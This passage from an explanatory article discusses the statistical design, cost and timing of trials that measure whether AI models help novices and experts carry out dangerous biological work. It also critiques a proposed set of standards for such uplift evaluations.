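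The same arithmetic limits what a repeat of the trial could show. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If these forecasts are exactly right and 5% succeed without AI, the 2026 trial would need about 2,200 people per group to detect the difference, and the 2030 trial about 320. Another trial with 76 per group would probably find no significant effect in either year. The forecasts may be too low, since earlier panels underestimated AI progress.

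### Standards for uplift trials

Most earlier trials of dangerous uplift were smaller than Active Site's. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) list published evaluations by AI companies and others, several of which had only eight or ten people per group or did not report a number. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so they propose that a trial should have at least 95% power, at the usual 5% significance threshold, to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They use a fivefold uplift as an example.

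Active Site's trial happens to be almost exactly large enough to meet this standard for a rise from 5% to 25%. But a fivefold threshold excludes smaller effects that would matter a great deal. Doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% would raise the risk from 0.3% to about 0.4% under either account of the forecasters' answers. That increase is more than three times the effect in the running example. Detecting the doubling with 95% power would take about 715 people per group.

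Vaccaro and colleagues also say that researchers should not treat a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect they would tolerate and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The upper limit of 2.62 in Active Site's trial rules out a fivefold effect but not a doubling. A company that had promised that uplift would be less than twofold could not use the trial to support that promise.

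Another part of the proposal could produce false alarms in small trials. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They would give the closest scrutiny to tasks that novices can't do at all without AI, where the ratio is infinite. But suppose a trial has ten people per group, and each person has a 5% chance of succeeding with or without AI. There is a 24% chance that nobody in the internet group succeeds and at least one person in the AI group does, which would make the ratio infinite even though AI had no effect.

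### Trials and the speed of AI

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 8,000 people per group would cost about $200 million. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says most of the costs were fixed, so a larger trial might cost less per person. The author compares the total with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

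Timing is another difficulty. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and they released four leading models while the trial was running. The author proposes testing several models together in a trial every six months, and running benchmarks on each new model in between. Each trial would show whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. This schedule would be acceptable only if companies could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download and run the model.

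Vaccaro and colleagues would also use the trials to fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift was high enough to cause concern. Fitting such an equation requires many trials. At two trials a year, collecting ten would take five years, and ten may still be too few, since one trial was enough to change the conclusion drawn from the ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer. Testing several models in each trial would add data faster, but models of the same generation may be too similar to show much about how uplift varies with benchmark scores.

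The proposal is also unclear about how well a harmless task has to predict a dangerous one before researchers can use it in a trial. The main text suggests that the harmless task should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. The appendix suggests a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

The METR author warns that a trial may underestimate what AI makes possible, because people take time to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted problems in a photograph of their cells. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, though more practice may still help.

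The trial also studied only novices. In a later comparison by Anthropic, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for dangerous biological work. Those with AI models averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Experts may be able to do more with AI help than novices can, but a score for a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out in a laboratory.
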